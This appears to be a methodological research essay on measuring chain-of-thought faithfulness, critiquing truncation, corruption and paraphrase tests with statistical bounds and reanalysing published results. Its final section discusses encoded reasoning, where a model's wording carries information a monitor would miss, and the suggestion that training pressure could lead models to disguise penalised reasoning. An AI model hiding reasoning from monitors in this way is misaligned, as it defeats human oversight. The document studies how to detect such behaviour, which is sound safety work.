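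How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on the form of the text. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 1,200 questions with a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. Ordinary chains of thought had an area of 10.8 on a 100-point scale. When the model instead split the question into subquestions and answered each in a separate context, the area rose to 20.5, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%. The larger area means the model relied on more of the text, and they take this as a sign of greater faithfulness. The model may simply need more of the subanswers before it can answer, because subanswers written in isolation can't drift early towards the final conclusion.

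Lanham and colleagues also tested models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, comparing only the answers each gave with the full text and with none. On seven of the eight sets, the text changed the answers of the 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest one. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, the text mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that, for a given task, only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully.

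### Disguised accuracy

A model that can answer from the question alone will usually give the same answer with and without its written reasoning, so it looks unfaithful regardless of how it uses that reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) make this objection in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*.

Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that are right with the text and $p_0$ the share that are right without it. An answer can change only if the model is wrong with the text, without it, or both, so the text can change at most $(1-p_1)+(1-p_0)$ of the answers. On ARC (Easy) this ceiling is 8%, so even a model that used all of its reasoning would have scored low. The ceiling is 22% on ARC (Challenge) and 34% on OpenBookQA, but the text changed fewer than 10% of the answers on each of these two, so the ceiling can't fully explain those results.

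Bentham and colleagues repeated the size comparison on three families of open models. They found that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the question, so their answers match for a trivial reason. To correct for this, they divided each model's match rate by how often it chose the same letter after the options were shuffled. The correction raised the $R^2$ between the score and accuracy (the share of variation that a straight line accounts for) from 0.025 to 0.74.

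The correction probably creates part of that correlation. Suppose there are four options and three models that all ignore their text. The first is always right. When the options are shuffled, it still picks the correct answer, so it repeats its letter only a quarter of the time. Dividing its match rate of 1 by 0.25 gives a score of 4. The second always chooses A and scores $1/1 = 1$. The third guesses at random and scores $0.25/0.25 = 1$. The score rises with accuracy even though none of the models uses its text. The ceiling is better evidence for the objection than the $R^2$ of 0.74.

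One of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments had already made a similar point in an online discussion, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). The researcher wrote that the results gave less positive evidence of faithfulness for larger models, but didn't clearly show that those models were less faithful. Each question had one correct answer, and larger models found it more often. A metric that needs a model to make mistakes works poorly when the model makes fewer of them. Another participant suggested comparing models of different sizes at the same level of performance, for example by using versions saved partway through training.

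A critic in the same discussion raised the more practical worry that nearly everyone will use the most capable model, so it is little comfort that a weaker one needs its chain of thought. The reply was that people will also give better models harder tasks, near the limit of their abilities, where the text should matter again. That is reasonable for hard tasks but offers less reassurance about harmful actions that are easy to plan.

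The objection also applies more to faithfulness than to reliance. If a model gets the right answer without its text, the text was unnecessary for that answer, and someone relying on a monitor would want to know that. But the text wasn't necessarily misleading. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic tests with human annotations and found that 69% of the reasoning people had labelled unfaithful accompanied wrong answers. A test that mainly flags easy questions would miss most of this reasoning. However, the annotators may have found faults more readily in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

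A finer score partly avoids the ceiling. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far truncation lowers the log-probability of the original answer, not just whether the answer changes. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 with the text and 0.70 without it, the answer stays the same, but its log-probability falls by about 0.35.

### Longer reasoning and harder questions

Tests on reasoning models support the reply about hard tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning and forced them to answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, even the earliest forced answers usually matched the final ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that require several steps, the forced answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

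In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found an even larger spread between tasks. They forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer never changed in 98% of cases where it had to select a software tool, 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of mathematics problems with numeric answers. Their headline figure, that answers change in only 32% of queries, is an average that depends heavily on the mix of tasks and seems to leave out brief changes that soon reversed. Their unsmoothed results, weighted by the size of each dataset, give about 37%.

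Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after its answer last changed. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that 54% and 64% of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning tokens on two sets of problems came after the answer was settled, and calls these tokens "slack".

But nobody can tell during a run whether the latest change to the answer will be the last. In *CALM* (2026), stopping DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed gave 46.0% accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 56.4% for the full reasoning. Some of the later text therefore improved accuracy. Even a check that leaves the answer unchanged would have changed it if there had been a mistake to find. Late text still contributes less than its length suggests. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens reduced accuracy by 8.6%.

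A forced answer also doesn't necessarily reflect a settled decision. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all". EXAONE-Deep endorsed that reading in 61.5% of cases after 128 tokens of reasoning, but in 17.9% at the end of its reasoning.

In the same study, many of Qwen3.5-9B's truncated traces produced no valid answer, and the analysis dropped 1,163 traces for this reason. If hard questions produce more invalid answers, dropping those traces brings back the selection problem that randomised edits are supposed to prevent. Counting them as wrong avoids this problem, but some answers will then appear to need the text only because the model needed it to finish its response properly.

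### What a cut removes

Truncation removes token positions along with the words. To try to separate the two effects, Lanham and colleagues used filler dots, varying their number from zero to the length of the longest chain of thought sampled for each question. Accuracy did not rise at any length, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

With filler as a third condition, the total effect splits into two parts: $$\text{text} - \text{nothing} = (\text{text} - \text{filler}) + (\text{filler} - \text{nothing}).$$

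On AQuA the text raised accuracy by 15 points and the dots by roughly nothing, so all 15 points fall in the first bracket. The content of the reasoning may not account for all of them, because that bracket also includes whatever the network can compute at the positions of real words but not at the positions of dots. For example, once "7.2%" appears in the text for the TV question, the network can use that figure at every later position, whereas dots contain no intermediate results to use.

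The dots' failure to help therefore shows only that extra positions alone weren't enough to improve this model's answers. Filler does help some newer models, which proves that unstated computation can raise accuracy, but not that the same computation takes place when a model writes real sentences.

Removing one sentence at a time is a narrower edit. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models and found that fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. But this method can undercount necessary steps. If the reasoning states the same result twice, removing either copy will change nothing, even if the model needs one of them.

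A model may also follow text that it doesn't need. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses truncation to test whether the model needs the text, and inserted errors to test whether the text constrains it. The two tests can give different results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that cutting the last part of the reasoning affected answers less than putting a wrong value there.

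### Bounding the share

Let $s$ be the share of runs in which the model would be right with the text and wrong without it. The two accuracies alone give only a range for $s$, as in the earlier corruption example with success rates of 70% and 40%.

1. Let $b$ be the share of runs in which the model would be right either way. The runs that are right with the text consist of these two groups, so $s = p_1 - b$.
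2. Since $b$ can't exceed $p_0$, $s$ must be at least $p_1 - p_0$. It also can't be negative.
3. Every run in $s$ is right with the text, so $s$ can't exceed $p_1$. Every run in $s$ is also wrong without the text, so $s$ can't exceed $1 - p_0$.

Together these give $$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0).$$

These are *Fréchet bounds*, a simple case of *partial identification*, which means finding the range of values that the data allow when they don't fix a single one. Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, give them in terms of the "probability of necessity", which here is the chance that a run that was right with the text would have been wrong without it. Multiplying their bounds by $p_1$ gives the ones above. Every value in the range is consistent with the two accuracies, so those accuracies alone can't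 narrow it.

If a model is right on 80% of runs with its text and 55% without it, then it needed the text to be right on at least 25% of runs and at most 45%.

The published accuracies from 2023 give some much wider ranges. On LogiQA, where the text raised accuracy by one point, the share of answers that needed it could be anywhere from 1% to 43%. The text may have hardly mattered, or every correct answer may have needed it while it spoiled nearly as many answers that would otherwise have been right. On ARC (Easy), the range is only 1% to 4%, because there were few wrong answers for the text to correct.

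The lower end is exact if the text never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but that isn't always true. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell from 71% without reasoning to 66% with it, so on at least about 5% of runs the model got the answer wrong with its reasoning when it would have been right without it.

A researcher can often narrow the range without any such assumption by calculating bounds for each question before averaging. Suppose that the invented pool contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

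| | Right with text | Right without text | Share that needed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 100% | 90% | exactly 10% |
| Hard questions | 60% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| Average of the two ranges | 80% | 55% | 25% to 35% |
| Pool treated as one question | 80% | 55% | 25% to 45% |

For the share to reach 45%, every run that was wrong without the text would have to be right with it. This is impossible, though the pooled accuracies don't show it, because 80% of runs on the hard questions were wrong without the text and only 60% were right with it.

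Calculating the range separately for each question never widens it, and can also raise its lower end. Suppose the text raises accuracy from 30% to 90% on half the questions and lowers it from 50% to 30% on the other half. The pooled lower bound is 20%, because the harm cancels some of the benefit. The separate lower bounds are 60% and 0%, which average 30%.

In the easy-and-hard example, we can also learn more about hidden computation from the narrower range. On 45% to 55% of all runs, the model would have been right with or without the text, so the computation it could do from the question alone was sufficient. It may still have used the text when it was there.

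### Greedy decoding and sampling

The range disappears if the model's output involves no chance. With *greedy decoding*, the model always takes the most probable next token, so it has one answer to each question with the text and one without it. A researcher can run the model under both conditions and count the questions it answers correctly only with the text. In the formula, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are then 0 or 1 for each question, so the two bounds coincide.

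The two bounds are equal if the model's answer is fixed in just one condition, either with or without the text. If the model always gets a question wrong without the text, then $p_0 = 0$ and both bounds equal $p_1$. If it always gets the question right without the text, both bounds are zero. A researcher can therefore sample chains of thought as usual and still learn $s$ exactly by always taking the most probable option as the question-only answer.

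If Lanham and colleagues took the most probable option as the answer, their data contain these pairs, and even the published summary is enough to narrow the range. The shares of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong add up to at most $C$, the share of all answers that changed, and they differ by $p_1 - p_0$, so $s \le (C + p_1 - p_0)/2$. On OpenBookQA, where $C$ was below 10%, this lowers the upper bound from 18% to about 6%.

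A greedy run may not be typical of sampled runs, and people usually use models with sampling. Greedy runs also aren't always exactly repeatable. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that exact replay depends less on random seeds than on whether the serving software gives the same result however it groups requests into batches.

When both answers are sampled, one run per condition doesn't necessarily give a matched pair. On the hard questions in the table, a run with the text is right 60% of the time and an independent run without it is wrong 80% of the time, so the researcher would see both in $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of pairs. Averaging this with 10% for the easy questions gives 29%. Treating 29% as the exact share of answers that needed the text assumes that chance affects the two answers independently. More pairs would make the estimate more precise without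 testing that assumption. To calculate the bounds, the researcher needs many runs per question. With 100 runs per question in each condition, the standard error of each accuracy can be as large as five percentage points.

Using the same random draws in both conditions would produce real pairs, but the result would depend on how the software turns a random number into a token. Suppose the answer to a hard question is a single token, either right or wrong. The software draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1, then goes down its list of options, adding up their probabilities, and picks the first option that brings the total above $u$.

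If the right answer is always first on the list, the model is right with the text when $u < 0.6$ and right without it when $u < 0.2$. The text makes the difference when $u$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, which is 40% of the time. If the software instead sorts the options by probability, the right answer still comes first with the text, but the wrong answer comes first without it, so the model without the text is right only when $u$ is at least 0.8. The text then makes the difference whenever $u < 0.6$, which is 60% of the time.

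The two cases have the same network and the same two success rates, but their results fall at opposite ends of the range. Mahale found that sorting by probability also sharply reduces how often two runs with shared draws agree. So for sampled answers, the exact share depends partly on the sampling software, while the bounds depend only on the model's probabilities.

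## Corruption: a large effect that came from the answer line

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia shows that a single sentence stating the answer can cause errors inserted into one part of a chain of thought to lower accuracy more than errors elsewhere. A larger drop in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the answer depends most on the reasoning in that part.

Garcia divided each worked solution from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into thirds. A program then corrupted every eligible step in one third by swapping arithmetic signs, adding one to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". The solutions ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." In an invented example, the last third might read "12 + 12 = 24. The answer is 24." After corruption it would read "13 − 13 = 25. The answer is 25." Corrupting the last third therefore changes both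 the final calculation and the stated answer.

Qwen 2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, read each solution and answered by greedy decoding. It did this for 100 original solutions and for 300 solutions without the answer sentence:

| Text the model read | Accuracy, original solutions | Accuracy, answer sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 96% |
| First third corrupted | 98% | 94% |
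| Middle third corrupted | 97% | 90% |
| Last third corrupted | 21% | 92% |
| Question only | 6% | 6% |

In the original solutions, the model seems to depend almost entirely on the last third. Deleting one sentence shrinks that drop from 76 points to 4, and the largest drop is then 6 points, in the middle third. (The paper describes this as a comparison on the same 300 problems, but the accuracies it prints for the original solutions come from 100. The gap is far too large for that to matter.)

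On 60 synthetic problems whose last steps don't state the answer, accuracy was more sensitive to corruption in the early steps. Corrupting the first third of the reasoning cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small open model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%.

Garcia presents the GSM8K test as a replication of the corruption test by Lanham and colleagues, but Lanham and colleagues let the model continue from the inserted error, whereas Garcia kept the rest of the text fixed. After an early error, the model in Garcia's test could therefore still read the right answer at the end. The result is strong evidence that tests on fixed text can mislead, but weaker evidence against the 2023 findings.

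### E-values for the two results

Suppose a researcher computed E-values for these results. The calculation below is only an illustration, and uses the formula from the smoking debate. For the original solutions, the ratio of the two accuracies is $0.97/0.21 = 4.62$, so $$E = 4.62 + \sqrt{4.62 \times 3.62} \approx 8.7.$$

The researcher could also count wrong answers, or use the square root of the odds ratio, which treats right and wrong answers alike:

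| | Original solutions | Answer sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies compared | 97% and 21% | 96% and 92% |
| E-value, counting right answers | 8.7 | 1.26 |
| E-value, counting wrong answers | 52 | 3.4 |
| E-value, from the square root of the odds ratio | 21.5 | 2.2 |

From the first result, a researcher would have concluded that the model relies heavily on the reasoning in the last third, and that is the conclusion that failed. It failed even though the result looks robust on every row and its E-value of 21.5 is slightly higher than the one for smoking and lung cancer.

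Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 76 points. Garcia chose the text and used the same problems in every condition, so no confounder explains the drop. But the edit also changed the answer line, so it was a mistake to credit the whole effect to the reasoning.

An E-value can't be used to detect this mistake, because it depends only on the two accuracies. It would still be 8.7 whether the edit had changed only the answer line or only the reasoning. The low E-value of 1.26 is equally uninformative about confounding. The 4-point drop also came from a controlled edit, and the main doubt about it is sampling error, since corruption turned 18 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right.

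### The answer line on its own

In a second experiment, Garcia left the reasoning correct and replaced only the final statement with a wrong one. On 500 problems, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 28%, and it gave the planted wrong answer 63% of the time.

The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when it was the last step of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header above the question.

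A third experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. These are Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracies, with 300 problems in each condition:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points for this model and by 31 for the larger Qwen3-8B. Garcia concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters far less than the answer line and puts its effect at one to five points, but that range comes only from cases where the answer line is right and the model can copy it. So the models use the reasoning, and they use it much more when it conflicts with the stated answer.

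The reasoning also matters when the model writes it. Garcia let Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 problems and forced an answer after each step. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete text. The model needed the earlier text to reach an answer. Once it had written the answer down, it could reasonably copy it, and a corruption test on finished text mostly measures that copying.

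The model copied the answer line about as often when the reasoning before it was its own. When Garcia put a wrong answer line after the model's own correct reasoning, the model followed it 69% of the time, compared with 63% for supplied solutions that someone else wrote.

### A limit on the unintended effect

A more useful sensitivity analysis would bound how much of the effect could have come from changes the experimenter didn't intend. Economists have a method for this kind of problem.

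Researchers often study a cause they can't control through an *instrument*, which changes the cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. This second requirement is the *exclusion restriction*. In a corruption test, the edit is the instrument, the correctness of the reasoning is the cause and the model's answer is the outcome. An edit that changes the answer line violates the restriction because it can affect the model's answer without going through the correctness of the reasoning.

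Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, developed ways to continue the analysis when the restriction may be false. The researcher specifies how large the other route might be and works out what remains. With $Z$ for the instrument, $X$ for the cause and $Y$ for the outcome, the model is $$Y = \beta X + \gamma Z + \varepsilon, \qquad X = \pi Z + v.$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of interest, $\gamma$ is the direct effect that the exclusion restriction sets to zero, $\pi$ is how far the instrument shifts the cause, and $\varepsilon$ and $v$ are everything else. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that the total effect of the instrument is $D = \gamma + \beta\pi$. Therefore $$\beta = \frac{D-\gamma}{\pi}.$$

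If every edit succeeds in corrupting the reasoning, then $\pi = 1$. If $\gamma$ lies between $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$, $$D-\gamma_{\max} \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; D-\gamma_{\min}.$$

In a corruption test, $D$ is the total drop in accuracy, $\gamma$ is the drop due to unintended changes and $\beta$ is the drop due to corrupted reasoning.

Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, suggest getting a believable value for $\gamma$ from a group in which the instrument can't shift the cause. Any effect the instrument has in that group must be direct.

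Van Kippersluis and Rietveld's main example concerns Catholic high schools in the United States. Researchers had used being Catholic as an instrument for attending one, and the standard calculation estimated that attendance raised the chance of going to college by 41 percentage points. But being Catholic also predicted going to college among eighth graders at public schools, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school. After subtracting this direct effect, van Kippersluis and Rietveld got an estimate of 6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

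The conflicting-answer experiment does the same job for the corruption test, because it changes the answer line and leaves the reasoning alone. As an illustration, Qwen 2.5-3B gives

$$D = 0.97-0.21 = 0.76, \qquad \gamma = 0.97-0.28 = 0.69, \qquad \beta = 0.76-0.69 = 0.07.$$

So the corrupted reasoning in the last third accounts for about 7 of the 76 points. The sampling error is roughly nine or ten points either way, mostly because the original test used only 100 problems.

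This method assumes that the direct effect is the same in both settings. For the answer line, the experiment that varied both parts shows that it isn't. A wrong answer line cost 60 points when the reasoning was correct and 93 when it was corrupted. The figure of 7 points therefore has a narrow meaning. It is the effect of corrupting the last third *when the answer line is already wrong*, which we can see by writing $p(r,a)$ for accuracy with reasoning $r$ and answer line $a$, where 1 means intact and 0 means corrupted: $$p(1,1)-p(0,0) = \underbrace{[\,p(1,1)-p(1,0)\,]}_{\text{answer line: }0.69} + \underbrace{[\,p(1,0)-p(0,0)\,]}_{\text{reasoning: }0.07}.$$

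The effect of corrupting the last third when the answer line is right would be $p(1,1)-p(0,1)$, which need not also be 7 points. It is probably small, because the model was still right 95% of the time when it read corrupted reasoning followed by the right answer.

The estimate of $\gamma$ also depends on the wording of the answer line. The conflicting-answer test used a more emphatic final statement than the original solutions did. If we instead use the 60-point loss from the other experiment, $\beta$ rises to 16 points. In another run, with 500 problems, a wrong final line determined only 39% of answers.

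A researcher who doesn't trust any single value for the answer line's effect can calculate a threshold instead. For the reasoning to account for more than half of the 76-point drop, the answer line would have to account for less than 38 points. The two direct estimates for this model are 69 and 60 points. Unlike an E-value, this threshold concerns the actual source of the error, the answer line, and another experiment can check it.

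#### Other unintended changes

We can sometimes limit how much of the drop an unintended fault explains without measuring $\gamma$. If a share $u$ of the edited texts has the fault, it can explain at most $100u$ points, because accuracy on those texts can't fall by more than 100 points.

Incoherence is one such fault. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), two people and a language model judged 1,000 corrupted chains of thought. Of the 925 on which all three agreed, 24.5% were incoherent, meaning unreadable, unrelated to the question or gibberish. If Garcia's edits had the same fault rate, incoherence could explain at most 24.5 of the 76 points. The answer line changed in essentially every edited solution, so $u$ is close to 1 for that fault, and it could explain all 76 points. Only an experiment that changes the answer line and the reasoning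 separately can show how much of the effect came from each.

Statistical adjustment can't replace that experiment. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, estimate the effect of one feature of a text while holding the distribution of everything else in it fixed. A computer's summary of "everything else" always leaves something out, so they bound the resulting error: $$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

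Here $\sigma$ measures how badly the summary predicts the outcome, and $\nu$ grows as the feature becomes easier to predict from the rest of the text. The researcher chooses $C_Y$, which describes how much the omitted material could add to the prediction of the outcome, and $C_D$, which describes how much it could add to the weighting of the texts.

The method requires that every kind of surrounding text can occur both with and without the feature. The original corruption test failed this requirement because it had no solutions with corrupted final reasoning and an intact answer line. Someone has to write such solutions before any method can separate the effect of corrupting the reasoning from the effect of corrupting the answer line.

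### Results by model size

The direct test, with correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, gave very different results across models:

| Model | Final statement | Accuracy | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | emphatic | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | emphatic | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | ordinary | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | ordinary | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | ordinary | 94% | 1% |
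| Phi-4 (14B) | ordinary | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | emphatic | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | emphatic | 52% | 48% |

(The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B includes answers with a stray minus sign. Without them it is 30%, but accuracy is zero either way.)

Garcia describes a steady decline with model size, from 100% at 7 billion parameters to 30% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion, but these figures mix model families and wordings. For Qwen 2.5 alone, with the ordinary statement, the figures at those sizes are 59%, 6% and 1%, which is still a steep decline.

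Size isn't the only factor, though. With the emphatic statement, Qwen 2.5-14B followed the wrong line 17.5% of the time, while the newer Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, doesn't seem to be the cause, because the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without it followed the wrong line 90% of the time.

The effect on corruption tests faded more slowly. With the original solutions, corrupting the last third lowered Qwen 2.5-14B's accuracy by 17 points, from 93% to 76%. Without the answer sentence, accuracy dropped by 2 points. The 32-billion-parameter model was right on all 100 solutions without the answer sentence, and no corruption lowered its accuracy by more than 2 points.

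Garcia concludes that the answer line no longer influences corruption tests at 32B. This is likely, since the 32B model almost never followed a wrong answer line. But the paper doesn't report how that model performed on corrupted *original* solutions, and measuring the influence requires results from both formats.

Qwen3-8B is harder to explain. It was right on every original solution, whichever third the program had corrupted, so the answer line caused no distortion there. But with the emphatic statement, it followed a wrong line 73% of the time. The paper counts this model as support for the general pattern, but the results look more like evidence that the wording of the last sentence can determine whether the problem appears.

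Garcia limits the main claims to text that ends with an explicit answer line and to open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The tests used one kind of corruption and greedy decoding, and in most of them the models read finished solutions. Garcia tested no models with over 100 billion parameters and leaves open whether the problem affects corruption tests on models of that size.

### Three proposed controls

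For future corruption tests, Garcia proposes that researchers

- check that the model does significantly better with the text than from the question alone
- record where the text states its answer
- corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

Qwen 2.5-3B's original result easily passes the first check, with 97% against 6%. Corrupting all three parts doesn't expose the problem either, since the result clearly points to the last third. Only the record of where the answer appears suggests a problem. Rerunning the test without the answer line settles the matter, and Garcia recommends this as part of applying the controls. I would treat that rerun as the essential control, since a study can include all the others and still reach the wrong conclusion.

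A solution can give its answer in a calculation as well as in a closing sentence, so recording where the answer appears takes some care. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a language model to find the first place where the complete correct answer appears. The model is instructed not to count hints, combine fragments from separate steps, or solve the problem itself. A researcher could use similar instructions to choose which sentences to remove before a corruption test.

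Another control is to damage a different part of the same text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests steps that seemed unnecessary by replacing each with a passage of equal length from another problem's reasoning. This changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the same replacement at a neighbouring step lowered it by 2 points. Because both edits insert unrelated text, the comparison controls for much of the general disruption, but it doesn't control for the effect of an answer line if one of the two steps contains it. Both effects are also small. On one set of logic problems, replacing the supposedly unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

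Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step and delete everything after it, so the model can't copy a later answer line. They measure how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls, and find the largest fall when the corrupted step is 70–85% of the way through the text. But this edit also changes more than one thing, because it removes all the later reasoning along with the answer line. If they compare against the complete original text, part of the fall comes from the deletion.

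### Eleven frontier models

The largest models in Garcia's tests are small by commercial standards. Saffarini applied a different corruption protocol to eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*. The companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, lists four kinds of edit to the model's own reasoning: an arithmetic error, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. Eleven models, four edits and 30 problems made 1,320 trials.

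In each trial, the model had to give two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. The protocol scored 56.1% of trials as faithful, with 67–69% for the newest models in the study and 35–42% for the smallest. Saffarini calls the reasoning "decorative" in roughly a fifth of trials, because the model's answer didn't change after the edit even though it could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request.

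Asking for two answers is better than recording one because it helps distinguish a model that can't follow the corrupted text from one that can but reaches its own answer independently. It doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the answer line, and neither abstract describes a control that does.

The missing control could bias the scores in either direction. Suppose a model's reasoning ends with "The answer is 24" and the experimenter corrupts an earlier step. If the last sentence stays the same, a model that copies its answer will still say 24 and seem to ignore its reasoning. If the edit also changes the last sentence to say 25, a model that copies its answer will seem to rely on its reasoning. The rise in scores from the smallest models to the newest could therefore reflect either greater reliance on the reasoning or a change in how often models copy a stated answer.

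Presentation strongly affected the results of Saffarini's other test. When asked whether a corrupted text contained an error, the models detected it in only 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without. When the text followed a "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, because the models only had to match strings. Running the 30 problems with and without the final answer statement would show whether the faithfulness scores are similarly sensitive to presentation.

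## Paraphrase: what an unchanged score can hide

Paraphrase tests look for *encoded reasoning*, in which the exact wording of a chain of thought carries information that helps the model but that a human reader would not notice. A monitor reading such text would see an ordinary argument and miss part of what produced the answer.

Lanham and colleagues suggested that training a model with rewards for correct answers and a preference for short responses might lead it to put more information into each word, and that penalising certain kinds of reasoning might lead it to disguise them.

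### The 2023 test

The team had a language model paraphrase the first sentence of each chain of thought, then the first two, and so on. The paraphraser was not given the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. The original model then wrote the rest of the reasoning and answered. Paraphrasing whole chains would have revealed little, because the model nearly always states its answer near the end and could repeat it.

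Paraphrasing the opening of the written reasoning left accuracy close to the original on almost every set of questions, no matter how much of the text was reworded. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the gains from reasoning probably didn't come from information encoded in the phrasing.

But on most of these sets, the chain of thought added little accuracy for the paraphrase to remove. It raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, the algebra problems, but by less than five points on six of the other sets, and it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag. If the wording had produced the entire one-point gain on LogiQA, destroying the wording would have lowered accuracy by only one point, which is easy to miss. So most of the evidence comes from AQuA. The model also wrote the later sentences in its own words, which could have restored some of what the paraphrase removed.

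### Equal scores, different answers

For this test, Lanham and colleagues reported accuracy but not how often answers changed. If accuracy is 70% both before and after paraphrasing, the share of runs that went from right to wrong equals the share that went from wrong to right, but each share could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, by the same reasoning as the Fréchet bounds for truncation.

Losses and gains in accuracy partly cancel in practice. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, had a model read summaries of loan applications and accept or reject them. Aggressively paraphrasing the summaries lowered its accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications it should have rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on those it should have accepted. The paraphraser had blurred exact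 figures and dropped details, which removed many of the reasons for rejecting an application. In one summary, it also changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses.

Counting flips on each question gives more information than accuracy does. But a model that samples its answers will sometimes flip even when the text stays the same, so the count needs a baseline from plain resampling.

For one question, let $p$ be the chance of a right answer with the original text and $q$ the chance with the paraphrase.

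1. Two independent runs on the original text disagree, one right and one wrong, with probability $2p(1-p)$. Two runs on the paraphrase disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$.
2. A run on the original and a run on the paraphrase disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$.
3. Subtracting the average of the two resampling rates from the rate in step 2 leaves exactly $(p-q)^2$.

Let $X$ be this excess flip rate, averaged over all questions. Then $$X \;\le\; \text{average of } |p-q| \;\le\; \sqrt{X}.$$ The left inequality holds because $|p-q|$ is at most 1, so squaring can't make it larger. The right inequality holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

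Suppose answers flip 24% of the time between the original and the paraphrase, and 20% of the time between two runs on the same text. Then $X = 0.04$, so the paraphrase changed each question's success rate by an average of between 4 and 20 points. If overall accuracy stayed at 70%, half of that change was loss and half was gain. The loss was therefore between 2 and 10 points, which is much narrower than 0 to 30.

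If $X$ were zero, the paraphrase would have left the success rate on every question unchanged. It could still have made some correct runs on a question wrong and equally many wrong runs correct, and more sampling would not reveal this.

The baseline has to match the test. When the model writes the rest of the reasoning after a paraphrased opening, the baseline runs should keep the original opening and have the model write a new continuation. Otherwise the excess will include flips caused by the new continuation.

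### An upper limit on the loss

An upper confidence limit on the loss in score summarizes a paraphrase test better than "no significant difference" does, because a small test can miss a large loss. The limit shows how large a loss is still consistent with the data.

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ questions once with each text. Let $d$ be the observed loss in accuracy and $f$ the share of questions on which the two runs disagree. The one-sided 95% upper limit is approximately $$d + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}}.$$

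With 1,000 questions, no observed loss and the 24% flip rate from the example, the limit is 2.5 points. Lowering it to one point would take about 6,500 questions. If only 10% of answers flipped, about 2,700 would be enough.

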